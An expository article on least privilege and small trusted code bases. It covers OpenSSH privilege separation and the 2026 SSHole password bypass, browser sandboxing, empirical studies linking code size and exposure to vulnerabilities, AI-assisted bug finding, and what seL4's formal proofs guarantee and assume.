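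A library that sshd loads at start-up is present in both the child and the monitor, and in the monitor it has all the monitor's rights. The distributors had therefore added liblzma to the server's TCB to send a short status message, probably without thinking of the library as part of the TCB. OpenSSH 9.8 added its own code to send that message without liblzma.

Distributors' changes to the server have also introduced ordinary bugs. SUSE's *Upstream information* describes a 2026 flaw in code that various distributions add to support GSSAPI, an interface to authentication systems such as Kerberos. When a client sent an unexpected message, the added code called a function that reported an error but did not stop the process, which then used variables it had never set. The OpenSSH developers' own version did not have the flaw.

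### Separate programs for separate stages

In the 2003 design the monitor and the child were copies of the same program, so each contained code that only the other needed. OpenSSH 9.8, released in July 2024, reduced sshd to a small program that listens for connections and starts another program, sshd-session, for each one. The listener no longer contains the SSH protocol code. OpenSSH 10.0, released in April 2025, moved the code that handles users before they log in to a third program, sshd-auth. The server unloads that code when authentication ends, according to OpenSSH's *release 10.0*. An attacker who corrupts sshd-auth therefore has less code in its memory to make use of, and a user who has logged in can no longer attack the authentication code.

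The boundaries that privilege separation adds also need checks. OpenSSH *release 10.4* (2026) introduced stricter validation of the connection state that its programs pass to each other, to protect against an attacker who already controls one of them. The release also made the server stop on Linux if it cannot turn on the system-call filter. Earlier versions logged an error and continued without the filter. qmail lacked this kind of runtime check for its memory limit.

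On a few old systems, OpenSSH's privilege separation ends at login. Provos and colleagues had warned that this must happen if the operating system cannot pass an open file from one process to another, because the monitor then cannot hand over a terminal. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* that on QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5 the process that serves a logged-in user still has root's rights. OpenSSH has disabled two forwarding features there and will end support for such systems unless their users help to find an alternative, according to its *Release Notes* (2026).

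The developers have also reduced the attack surface. OpenSSH 10.5 (2026) made the server check whether it accepts a key's type before parsing the key, so strangers can no longer reach the parsing code for types that the administrator has turned off. A researcher at Anthropic suggested the change. According to the release notes, the developers received many reports of security bugs found by AI models or with their help, and in several cases a second researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. The developers concluded that attackers could probably find these bugs too, and began releasing fixes more often.

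### A password bypass in the trusted part

Two flaws disclosed in 2026 concerned decisions about who may log in, which the 2003 design assigns to the monitor. The first, CVE-2026-35414, involved login certificates, which list the names their holder may use. OpenSSH misread some of these lists when the issuing authority used commas in certain ways. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High Severity Vulnerability in OpenSSH* that someone who could already log in might gain root access. SUSE called the conditions uncommon and rated the severity 4.2 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 8.1.

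The second flaw, nicknamed SSHole, was more serious where it applied. A Unix system stores a scrambled form of each password, its hash, and marks an account that has no password with an asterisk. No hash consists of a single asterisk, so no password should ever match. Alpine Linux's *Security advisory* (2026) explains how one could:

1. The attacker names an account marked with an asterisk and sends a password of 257 to 1,024 bytes.
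2. The server needs a "salt", the random prefix used in hashing, but this account has none, so it borrows one from another account.
3. It passes the password and the borrowed salt to the hashing function of musl, the C library that Alpine uses.
4. That function refuses passwords longer than 256 bytes and returns an asterisk to indicate an error.
5. The server compares the result with the stored asterisk, finds that they match, and lets the attacker in.

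Özgün Kültekin, who found the flaw, traced its history in *sshole* (2026) through three decisions that each made sense on their own, two of them security measures. The musl developers chose the asterisk in 2012 because it could never match a real password hash, and added the length limit three weeks later so that nobody could tie up a server with enormous passwords. OpenSSH began borrowing salts in 2016 because a quick refusal had revealed which user names did not exist.

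The mistake would have been hard to find by reading the trusted code, even though there is little of it. In the 2003 count, only 803 privileged lines of OpenSSH handled authentication, but that count left out the C library, where the asterisk came from. Four days before Kültekin found the flaw, OpenSSH's developers had fixed a different bug four lines above it, in the function that picks the salt. Kültekin found the flaw by using AI agents to build the server in every available configuration and try about 17,600 unusual logins on each. Every build gave the same results except the one that used musl without PAM, the separate system that most Linux distributions use to check passwords.

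The OpenSSH developers placed the root cause outside their own program, as Bernstein had with the memory limit, but unlike him they changed the program anyway. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) quotes Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, as saying that the team had learned of the problem only the day before. They hurried because AI agents had recently been rediscovering bugs, sometimes within hours, which makes it dangerous to keep a known flaw secret for long. *SSHole (CVE-2026-123158) Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) recorded a public exploit about four hours after the fix appeared and the first possible attack about four hours after that. *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026) reported that botnets and cryptocurrency miners were using the flaw by 9 November.

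The child process stayed confined throughout the attack. The attacker used the password request as intended, and the trusted monitor returned the wrong result because of a false assumption about the library beneath it. Confinement protects against code that has been taken over, but the monitor still has to check passwords correctly.

### Browsers and chains of flaws

Web browsers run far more complicated code from strangers than login servers do. Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, divides its work in a similar way between a sandboxed *renderer*, which interprets web pages and runs their scripts, and a privileged browser process, which handles files, the network and the screen on the renderer's behalf. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson, Reis and the Google Chrome Team, 2008) examined recently disclosed flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and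 Safari, and found that about 70% of those that let an attacker run code would have been in the renderer under Chromium's design.

That figure is close to the estimate for OpenSSH, but the Chromium team counted flaws instead of lines of code, so it did not have to assume that flaws are evenly spread. The Chromium figure has a different weakness, since flaws in other browsers may not predict the flaws in a new one.

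An attacker who takes over a renderer needs a second flaw, in the browser process or the operating system, to install software or read the user's files. In 2012 a contestant known as Pinkie Pie won a Google competition by chaining six bugs to escape Chrome's sandbox. The need to chain bugs helps the defender, because fixing any one of them breaks the chain. It helps less if the attacker has a reliable sandbox escape, which can be combined with each new renderer flaw.

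In the 2008 design, pages from different websites could share a renderer, and the sandbox did not protect one site's data from another. An attacker who wanted a user's webmail, rather than the files on the disk, could therefore succeed without the second flaw. In 2018, Google gave each site its own renderer process in the desktop version of Chrome, which limits a hijacked renderer to one site's data.

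## Whether code size and attack surface predict vulnerabilities

The designers of OpenSSH's privilege separation estimated its benefit from line counts, which assumes that vulnerabilities increase with the amount of code. Attack surface reduction instead assumes that programs with more exposed entry points have more vulnerabilities that attackers can use. Even if both assumptions are true, engineers still would not know whether removing code or exposure prevents attacks, because the code that is easiest to remove may be code that no attacker could have reached.

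### What a count of vulnerabilities measures

Researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that people have found and reported. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* traces 140 vulnerabilities reported in the OpenBSD operating system between 1998 and 2005. It notes that such reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or with what skill.

Two other counts show how much this matters. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) gives 66 reported vulnerabilities for Windows Vista. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, gave its total as 188.

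| Software | Lines of code | Reported vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, 1998–2005 | 21.3 million, including changed lines | 140 | 0.0066 |
| Windows Vista, to April 2009 | over 40 million | 66 | under 0.0017 |
| curl, to May 2026 | 176,000 | 188 | 1.07 |

At face value, curl has about 160 times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD. Some of that gap comes from how flaws and lines were counted. curl's total covers its whole history, and its developers have written each line about four times on average. Dividing by all the lines they wrote lowers the rate to about 0.26, which is still some 40 times OpenBSD's. Ozment and Schechter also counted closely related OpenBSD flaws as one. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects how exposed curl is and how thoroughly people have searched it for flaws. It has over twenty billion installations, its main job is to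 exchange data with other machines, and people have audited and tested it for years. For similar reasons, few security engineers would conclude from vulnerabilities per line that Vista's code was safer than curl's.

The first section's calculation used an assumed rate of 0.5 relevant flaws per thousand lines. At OpenBSD's reported rate, a trusted part of 10,000 lines would have a 94% chance of containing no flaw, while at curl's lower rate of 0.26 the chance would be about 8%. Both rates leave out undiscovered flaws, so even 8% may be too high.

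The number of reported vulnerabilities can also rise while the code improves. After the Heartbleed flaw in the cryptographic library OpenSSL became public in 2014, its developers tripled their monthly changes, simplified the code, and by the end of 2016 had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by the number of new reports, OpenSSL would have seemed to be getting worse. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, similarly found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to the Mozilla project rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because additional workers find more flaws, or because they join in when there are more flaws to fix.

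### Scoring exposure

Howard's attack surface score for Windows depended on a list of entry points that attackers had already used. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a measure that would work for any program. They divided the attack surface into three kinds of resource. *Methods* are the functions through which data enters or leaves the program, *channels* are connections such as network sockets, and *data* means items, such as files, that an attacker can read or write.

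Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, the privilege it runs with indicates the damage potential, and the access rights an attacker must first acquire indicate the effort. Summing the ratios separately for methods, channels and data gives three totals.

Suppose that a file server has ten functions that run as root and accept data from anyone, and twenty that run as an ordinary user and accept data only after login. Assumed damage values are 5 for root and 3 for an ordinary user. Assumed effort values are 1 for access without a login, 3 for access with one, and 4 for administrator access. The functions give a method total of 10 × 5/1 + 20 × 3/3 = 70. One socket open to everyone gives a channel total of 1/1 = 1, and four settings files that only an administrator can change give a data total of 4 × 1/4 = 1. The server's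 attack surface is (70, 1, 1).

The engineers could cut the score from 70 to 50 by deleting all twenty functions for logged-in users. They could also reach 50 by keeping every function and running the ten exposed ones as an ordinary user, since 10 × 3/1 + 20 × 3/3 = 50. The two designs score the same, but only the first has functions, ten of them, through which a stranger might become root. As with Howard's score, fixing bugs would not change the total. "Effort" here means the access an attacker needs, which has little to do with how long it takes to find a flaw.

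Measuring attack surface also takes expert judgment and manual effort, as Theisen, Herzig and colleagues noted in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015). They added that counting the functions at a program's boundary misses the internal code that hostile data then passes through. They looked for a less laborious method and tested it on the known vulnerabilities of Windows 8.

### Predicting which parts of Windows were vulnerable

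Zimmermann and colleagues had already tried to predict which Vista *binaries*, compiled files such as programs and libraries, would be vulnerable. They counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release. For each one, they collected measures of size, complexity, testing, links to other binaries, how often engineers had edited it, and how Microsoft had organised those engineers.

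Larger binaries tended to have more vulnerabilities. The Spearman correlation between total lines of code and vulnerabilities was 0.281, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the number of edits had a higher correlation, at 0.292, and the researchers called all the effects small.

They may have understated how well size predicts vulnerabilities. When almost every binary has zero vulnerabilities, nearly all of them tie for the lowest rank, and no measure can have a correlation with vulnerabilities close to 1. If 5% of binaries were vulnerable (an assumed figure) and all of them were larger than every clean binary, the correlation would still be only about 0.38.

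Still, a defender cannot locate the flaws from a correlation across thousands of files. The researchers trained a statistical model on two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. They reported *precision*, the share of flagged binaries that were vulnerable, and *recall*, the share of vulnerable binaries that the model flagged. The best median precision was 0.667. Recall with all the measures combined was only about 0.2, so the model missed about four in five vulnerable binaries, and a team cannot treat unflagged binaries as safe. The models were more useful for ranking which binaries to review first. The binary that a model rated most at risk was vulnerable between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the measures used.

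Another model, which used only the names of the binaries that each binary depended on, raised median recall to 0.40, with precision of 0.60. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that these dependencies indicate what a binary does. Binaries that connect to the internet, for example, depend on many of the same libraries and face similar attacks. These results suggest that a program's function can be a better predictor of its risk than its size.

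Theisen and colleagues measured exposure more directly. When a program crashes, Windows can record a *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were in the middle of running. The researchers reasoned that code in the trace of a crash that a user set off is code that users can reach, so an attacker may reach it too. They left out crashes that hardware faults had caused. Crashes in ordinary programs and in the Windows kernel together implicated 48.4% of binaries, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. (The separate shares of binaries, 40.2% and 7.1%, add up to only 47.3%, so at least one printed figure must be slightly off.)

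The binaries in the traces had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities per binary as the others. Vulnerabilities were even more concentrated in the binaries that crashed when Microsoft's testers fed Windows malformed data, which made up 0.9% of binaries but contained 14.9% of the vulnerabilities.

Exposure is only one possible explanation. Code that crashes often may be bad code, and larger or busier binaries have more chances to appear in a trace. Security researchers also look for flaws by making programs crash, so they may find most vulnerabilities in code that already appears in crash reports. Theisen and colleagues acknowledged that they could check their method only against known vulnerabilities, which may favour code where people had found flaws before.

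Their result also implies that *debloating*, the removal of code that users do not need, can remove a lot of code but few vulnerabilities. If Microsoft had deleted every binary that never appeared in a crash, Windows 8 would have lost about half its binaries but only 5.4% of its known vulnerabilities, and those were probably among the hardest to reach. To deal with most of the vulnerabilities, the engineers would have had to delete binaries that people were using, or confine them to limit the damage their flaws could cause.

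Knowing which code was exposed hardly improved prediction. When the researchers applied a model like Zimmermann's only to binaries in the traces, recall rose from 0.07 to 0.10 and precision stayed at 0.5. For individual source files, precision rose from 0.5 to 0.69, but recall rose only from 0.02 to 0.05.

### The age of the code

Another possibility is that old code is safer because people have already found many of its flaws. Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority and whose full history of changes is public. They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, and followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years. For each vulnerability, they searched earlier code by hand to find when the flaw first appeared.

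In their results, old code's share of the vulnerabilities roughly matched its share of the lines, but the link between size and vulnerabilities was much weaker between releases. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities dated from version 2.3 or earlier. People found nine vulnerabilities within four years in the roughly 420,000 lines that version 2.4 added or changed, but none in the roughly 400,000 lines that version 2.8 added or changed.

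For the eight releases old enough to compare, the correlation between changed lines and vulnerabilities was 0.53, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a link, because with only eight releases the correlation had to reach about 0.74 to be significant. Ozment and Schechter thought the purpose of the new code might explain the difference between releases. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and security code of this kind may be harder to get right, attract more scrutiny, or both.

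The finding on age was clearer, as people reported 58 vulnerabilities from the original code in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. A statistical model that fitted the data implied that they had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. Progress was slow, and finding the first half of the reported vulnerabilities took more than two and a half years.

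Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter thought his database often gave the wrong date for when a flaw entered the code, and had checked those dates themselves. But like him, they had no measure of search effort, so the decline might partly reflect fading interest in old code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and again found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable. They added that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from finding and fixing old flaws.

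If so, replacing a large old component with a small new one discards years of repairs, and the new code may be less secure until people have searched it as thoroughly for flaws. OpenSSH's regreSSHion flaw came from a smaller change of this kind. A small trusted component benefits most from age if its developers can leave it unchanged, which is easier when it does little.

### What a microkernel might have prevented

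Moving code out of the trusted part of a system changes what a flaw in that code can do, and none of the prediction studies measured this effect. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) tried to estimate it by asking what would have happened to Linux's worst flaws in an operating system that offered everything Linux does but ran on the microkernel seL4. Linux runs its device drivers, file systems and network code inside the kernel with full privileges. The researchers put the Linux kernel at about 26 million lines of code, against about 9,000 for seL4, which has a mathematical proof of correctness.

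The researchers took all 115 Linux flaws rated critical in the public CVE catalogue as of late 2017. They imagined a bug-free application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display, and judged how an attacker could use each flaw to harm it. Two of them classified every flaw independently, and the third settled any disagreements. They had too little information to classify three of the flaws.

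| Judged effect of the new design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated, even without a proof | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of a service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but the attacker could still read or alter data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

One of the eliminated flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, a malicious network packet could crash the kernel and possibly run the attacker's code in it. On a microkernel, the driver would be an ordinary process that the imagined application did not use, so taking it over would not affect the application. One of the unaffected flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needed access to a hardware connection that could also rewrite the phone's firmware. An attacker could use that access to take control before any kernel had started.

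The researchers judged that a verified microkernel would eliminate 40% of the flaws and that 96% would no longer be critical, meaning that an attacker could not use them to take over the whole system. But more than a third of the flaws could still expose or corrupt the application's data.

The 12 flaws that only a proof would eliminate are the best evidence about code size. They were in code for tasks that every kernel has to perform, such as managing memory tables. seL4 is less than a two-thousandth of the size of Linux, so if flaws were spread evenly, code of that size would have contained none of the 112. Linux's code for these tasks is no doubt much longer than seL4's, but the gap between 12 and none is still large. This supports the suspicion that designers who shrink a kernel are left with the part that is hardest to get right.

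The percentages depend on what the imagined application uses. In *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), Heiser explained that most of the 43 weakly reduced flaws let an attacker control the graphics processor and so alter what the user sees. A program with no display would be safe from these. Moving just over half of the 43 into the top row would raise that row's share from 29% to about 49%. But a program that used the wireless USB driver would be exposed to that driver's flaw.

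The classifications also depend on the judgment of people with a stake in the answer, since Heiser has spent decades developing microkernels and works on seL4. Biggs and colleagues explained in their text why a file-system flaw should count only as a loss of service, but their full table also lists it as a threat to secrecy and integrity. When a reader of Heiser's article asked why two apparently similar USB flaws were classified differently, Heiser replied that the details were hard to reconstruct after more than five years. Neither case would change the overall result much, but an independent classification would be useful.

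The researchers put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, assuming that the flaws are independent, but they do not appear to be. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, although the list goes back to 1999. Twelve have almost consecutive numbers and identical classifications. Some people were probably working through particular drivers at the time, so the sample partly reflects what they chose to examine.

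The study is also limited because nobody had built the microkernel operating system in its comparison. The researchers cited existing microkernel systems such as QNX as evidence that engineers can keep services separate. But a new system would have its own flaws, in the services and in the messages between them, and the study counted only the flaws that would go away. When a reader said that no microkernel system could yet run all the server software available for Linux, Heiser conceded that anyone who wants full compatibility is stuck with Linux.

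The study is also better evidence about confinement than about total code size, because the new system might contain as many lines as Linux and the same driver bugs.

### Searching old code with AI models

By 2026, AI models had made it much cheaper to search code for flaws, which gave researchers a new way to check the older counts. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers were known for looking hard for flaws. It must have entered the code around 1999, so it was there for most of Ozment and Schechter's study period and for the longer one used by Shi and colleagues.

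One old flaw does not refute the finding that code improves with age. Ozment and Schechter's own model implied that about a third of the original vulnerabilities were still hidden in 2005. But the decline in reports depended on the methods people had for finding flaws at the time. If a new method makes obscure flaws easy to find, reports of vulnerabilities in old code can suddenly increase again.

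curl had a milder experience. Several other AI tools had already examined it, and over eight to ten months their findings had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. In May 2026 the project received the results of a scan with Mythos, which someone with access to the model had run on its behalf. The scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team rejected three as false alarms about documented behaviour, classed one as an ordinary bug, and accepted one as a vulnerability of low severity. The scan also turned up about twenty bugs that were not security flaws.

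Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since he saw no sign that it found better or more advanced problems than earlier tools. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had run while the easy bugs were still there to find, so the raw counts are not a fair comparison. Mythos's single finding also did not mean that curl had no flaws left, since another AI system later reported six vulnerabilities in it.

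The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, even though curl is written in C, where a small mistake can corrupt memory. The scan's report credited shared protections. The developers limit how large curl's text buffers can grow, set an explicit maximum whenever the program reads a number, and check for overflow when it copies memory. The overflow in qmail came from a missing limit of this kind. Such protections remove whole classes of bugs without making the program smaller, which is another reason two programs of equal size can differ greatly in safety.

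AI search could also give a better estimate of how many flaws remain, if researchers ran two systems on the same version of a program and compared the results. Suppose each system finds 20 real flaws, and 10 of them are the same. The second system has found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all the flaws in the program. The total would then be about 40, and since the two systems found 30 between them, about 10 would still be unknown. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both systems will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. curl's history can't be used for this estimate, because the developers fixed what each tool found before the next tool ran.

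## Verified kernels: what the seL4 proofs establish

On 29 July 2009, the developers of the seL4 microkernel completed a proof that its C code does only what its specification allows, a property called *functional correctness*. Even a thorough search for flaws could not establish this, because some may remain. A kernel justifies the effort because it runs in the processor's privileged mode, where no other software can contain its faults.

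### How the kernel controls access

seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. It stays small, as Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4*, because the kernel contains nothing that could work outside it. It provides threads, separate address spaces, calls and signals between processes, limits on processor time, and basic handling of interrupts. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary processes. Even memory allocation happens outside, since at start-up the kernel hands all free memory to the first process, which decides how to share it out. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, acknowledged that this leaves memory allocation in the TCB, but engineers can at least verify it separately.

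A process can act on a resource only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names the resource and grants specified rights to it. The kernel keeps capabilities in tables that processes cannot write to directly, and a process refers to a capability by its position in the table. Suppose a camera driver wants to let a display program read a picture:

1. The driver holds a capability to some free memory. It asks the kernel to turn part of that memory into a *frame*, a block that programs can use for data.
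2. The processor switches to privileged mode and runs the kernel, which looks up the table position the driver gave. It checks that the capability there is for free memory and that enough is left. If a check fails, the kernel returns an error.
3. If the checks succeed, the kernel creates the frame and puts a capability for it in the driver's table.
4. The driver derives a second capability that allows only reading, and passes it to the display program.
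5. The display program asks the kernel to make the frame visible at some address. Even if it requests write access, it gets only read access. The kernel records this in a page table, which the hardware consults whenever the program uses memory.

After step 5, the display program reads the picture without calling the kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, and a page table stores such results. So if the driver revokes the display program's capability, the kernel must also remove the page table entry.

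Capabilities also help with the *confused deputy* problem, which Sendmail had, where a program with more rights than its callers can be tricked into misusing them. On seL4, a mail server could read a user's forwarding file using a capability that the user supplied, and a user who had no capability for someone else's file could not supply one.

### What refinement means

The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, the executable specification defines how, and the C code implements it efficiently. One description *refines* another if it allows only behaviour that the other also allows. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

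The scheduler, which chooses the thread to run next, is a small example. Suppose threads A and B are ready, thread C is waiting for a message, and B has the highest priority.

| Description | Rule | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any ready thread, or the idle thread | A, B or idle |
| Executable specification | The first ready thread of the highest priority | B |
| C code | The same search, using linked lists in memory | B |

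If a bug made the C code run thread C, neither specification would have a matching choice and the proof would fail. If the code ran A, it would satisfy the abstract specification but not the executable one. The abstract rule always permits the idle thread, so a kernel that never ran any program would also satisfy that rule. Refinement therefore rules out forbidden behaviour but cannot guarantee useful behaviour that the specification leaves optional.

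To cover every possible run, the researchers defined a relation R(σ, s) between states σ of the specification and states s of the code. They proved for each kind of step that whenever R(σ, s) holds and the code can move from s to s′, the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. So if the two start in related states, every run of the code has a matching run in the specification. The model lets user programs make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones.

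Klein and colleagues used the C code `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x` to show how proof differs from testing. Two tests can execute every part of it without an error, yet it divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, and when x is −1 and y is 0. They counted these two bugs, but the code can also overflow. If x is the most negative integer the machine can store and y is −1, the result is too large to store, and the C standard does not define what happens. The seL4 proof had to rule out overflows like this throughout the verified code.

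A proof about the kernel's C code leaves the compiler in the trusted computing base. For 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, a separate set of tools proves that the compiled kernel has the behavior assumed in the C proof. James Anderson had earlier accepted such a check as an alternative to certifying the compiler.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel that let every process read all of memory would be functionally correct if its specification allowed it. The researchers therefore also proved security properties of the specification, and the refinement proof extends those properties to the code. *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* summarises integrity as "no write without authority" and confidentiality as "no read without authority".

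The integrity theorem shows that a program can change only what its capabilities permit. This supports the confinement premise, because a designer can work out the most damage a program could do without having to read its code. But integrity does not prevent leaks. A kernel call that copied program A's secret into program B's memory at B's request would satisfy integrity, because it would change only memory that B may change.

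Proving confidentiality requires comparing two runs that differ only in A's secret. If everything B can observe is the same in both, B cannot learn the secret. Confidentiality is harder to carry over from the specification to the code. For example, the specification allows the scheduler to run any ready thread, so code that made the choice depend on A's secret would satisfy the specification and still leak information.

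The confidentiality proof needs a schedule that programs cannot influence. The schedule divides programs into groups called *domains*, each with its own share of processor time, and protects domains from each other but not threads within a domain from one another. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single schedule into the kernel for the lifetime of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has verified a version that can load different schedules, for instance one with longer turns during start-up. The confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not timing channels.

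A third theorem, availability, states that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. The kernel's memory management helps ensure this by making each program supply memory from its own share for anything it asks the kernel to create, so no program can exhaust memory that belongs to others.

All three theorems hold only if the system is suitably configured. If a designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow those writes.

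### What the proofs cost

The first verified version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line it verified. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues attributed about 20 of these to the proof, including nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. They estimated that building and verifying another such kernel would take eight person-years.

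*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost at $362 per line of code for correctness and $78 for the security proofs. It compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification that gives weaker guarantees. Half of its authors worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on kernels of this type. The rule of thumb is also weak evidence of what certifying seL4 would have cost.

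The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and the rest through verification. That is about 20 bugs per thousand lines. Heiser's rule of thumb for software in general is one to three, but the comparison is loose because the seL4 code was new. Most of the bugs were simple slips, such as typos and misreadings of the specification, because the team had already found the deeper ones while proving the executable specification. That proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs in algorithms or design.

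The effort needed to change a verified kernel depends more on whether the change breaks existing assumptions than on its size. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to update the proof. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions about how the kernel used capabilities, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

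Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. By that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as large would need a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years instead of the 11 spent specifically on proving seL4. The proofs have grown to well over a million lines as the kernel has gained features and moved to new processors.

AI may weaken this constraint. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that a system combining a language model with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark. AI probably saves less labour than that figure suggests. A benchmark theorem comes with a correct statement, and its proof can draw on a large body of definitions and earlier results, which *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) calls the proof context.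 In the first stage of the original project, 80% of the effort went into establishing *invariants*, facts about the kernel that must always hold. *PROMISE* (2026) points out that generated proofs must also keep working as the code changes.

Larger AI projects outside seL4 are more encouraging. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, reported that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections. That is about fifteen times the size of the original seL4 proof, although proof lines in different languages are not equivalent. These projects suggest that extending seL4's proofs will take much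 less work, but they do not measure how much less. If proofs do become easy to produce, the length of the code will matter less and the length of the specification will matter more, because people must still read it.

### Which versions the proofs cover

The proofs apply to particular configurations of seL4. The table gives the widest coverage for each type of processor.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code |
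|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except an optimised path for common calls | No | No | No |

A different configuration may lack much of this verification. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only a functional correctness proof for the versions that support hardware virtualization.

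The proofs cover seL4 only when it runs on one processor core. seL4 can also run as one kernel shared between cores, but that version is unverified, so a developer who turns on a second core for speed loses the proofs' guarantees. Researchers are working on a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and would let them reuse much of the existing proof.

Two kinds of timing guarantee are also incomplete. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for a RISC-V version that can strictly limit each task's processor time, and is still working on the proof for the 64-bit Arm version. Researchers had calculated the longest time kernel operations could take on an older Arm processor. That analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings, but Heiser says they have re-established it for open-source RISC-V processors.

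### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that must hold for the theorems to apply. The consequences of a false assumption depend on which one it is.

| Assumption | What a failure could permit |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | One thread reads or alters another's register values |
| The kernel manages caches and stored address translations correctly | A program keeps access to memory it should have lost, or the kernel crashes |
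| The boot code sets up a valid initial state | Two isolated programs start with access to the same memory |
| The conditions for the kernel's own use of virtual memory are complete | The kernel reads or writes the wrong memory |
| Devices do not misuse direct memory access | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware works as modelled | Any of the guarantees fails |
| The model includes every information channel | A program learns a secret from timing |

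The foundation also assumes that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but considers failures there much less likely.

A calculation with the first section's assumed rate of 0.5 flaws per thousand lines shows how much these assumptions matter. The first version had 9,300 lines of C and assembly code, so without a proof it would have about a 1% chance of containing no flaw. If the 7,500 verified lines are treated as free of flaws, the chance that the other 1,800 lines, which are boot and assembly code, contain none is about 41%. The real risk from boot code may be lower, because it finishes before any untrusted program starts.

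Direct memory access is a serious exception to confinement. Many devices copy data straight into memory at addresses their drivers choose. A hostile driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel, even though the driver is an ordinary process. Such a driver has to be correct unless hardware called an IOMMU restricts the device's access to memory. No verified configuration includes an IOMMU. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, reduces the problem by keeping drivers small. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent.

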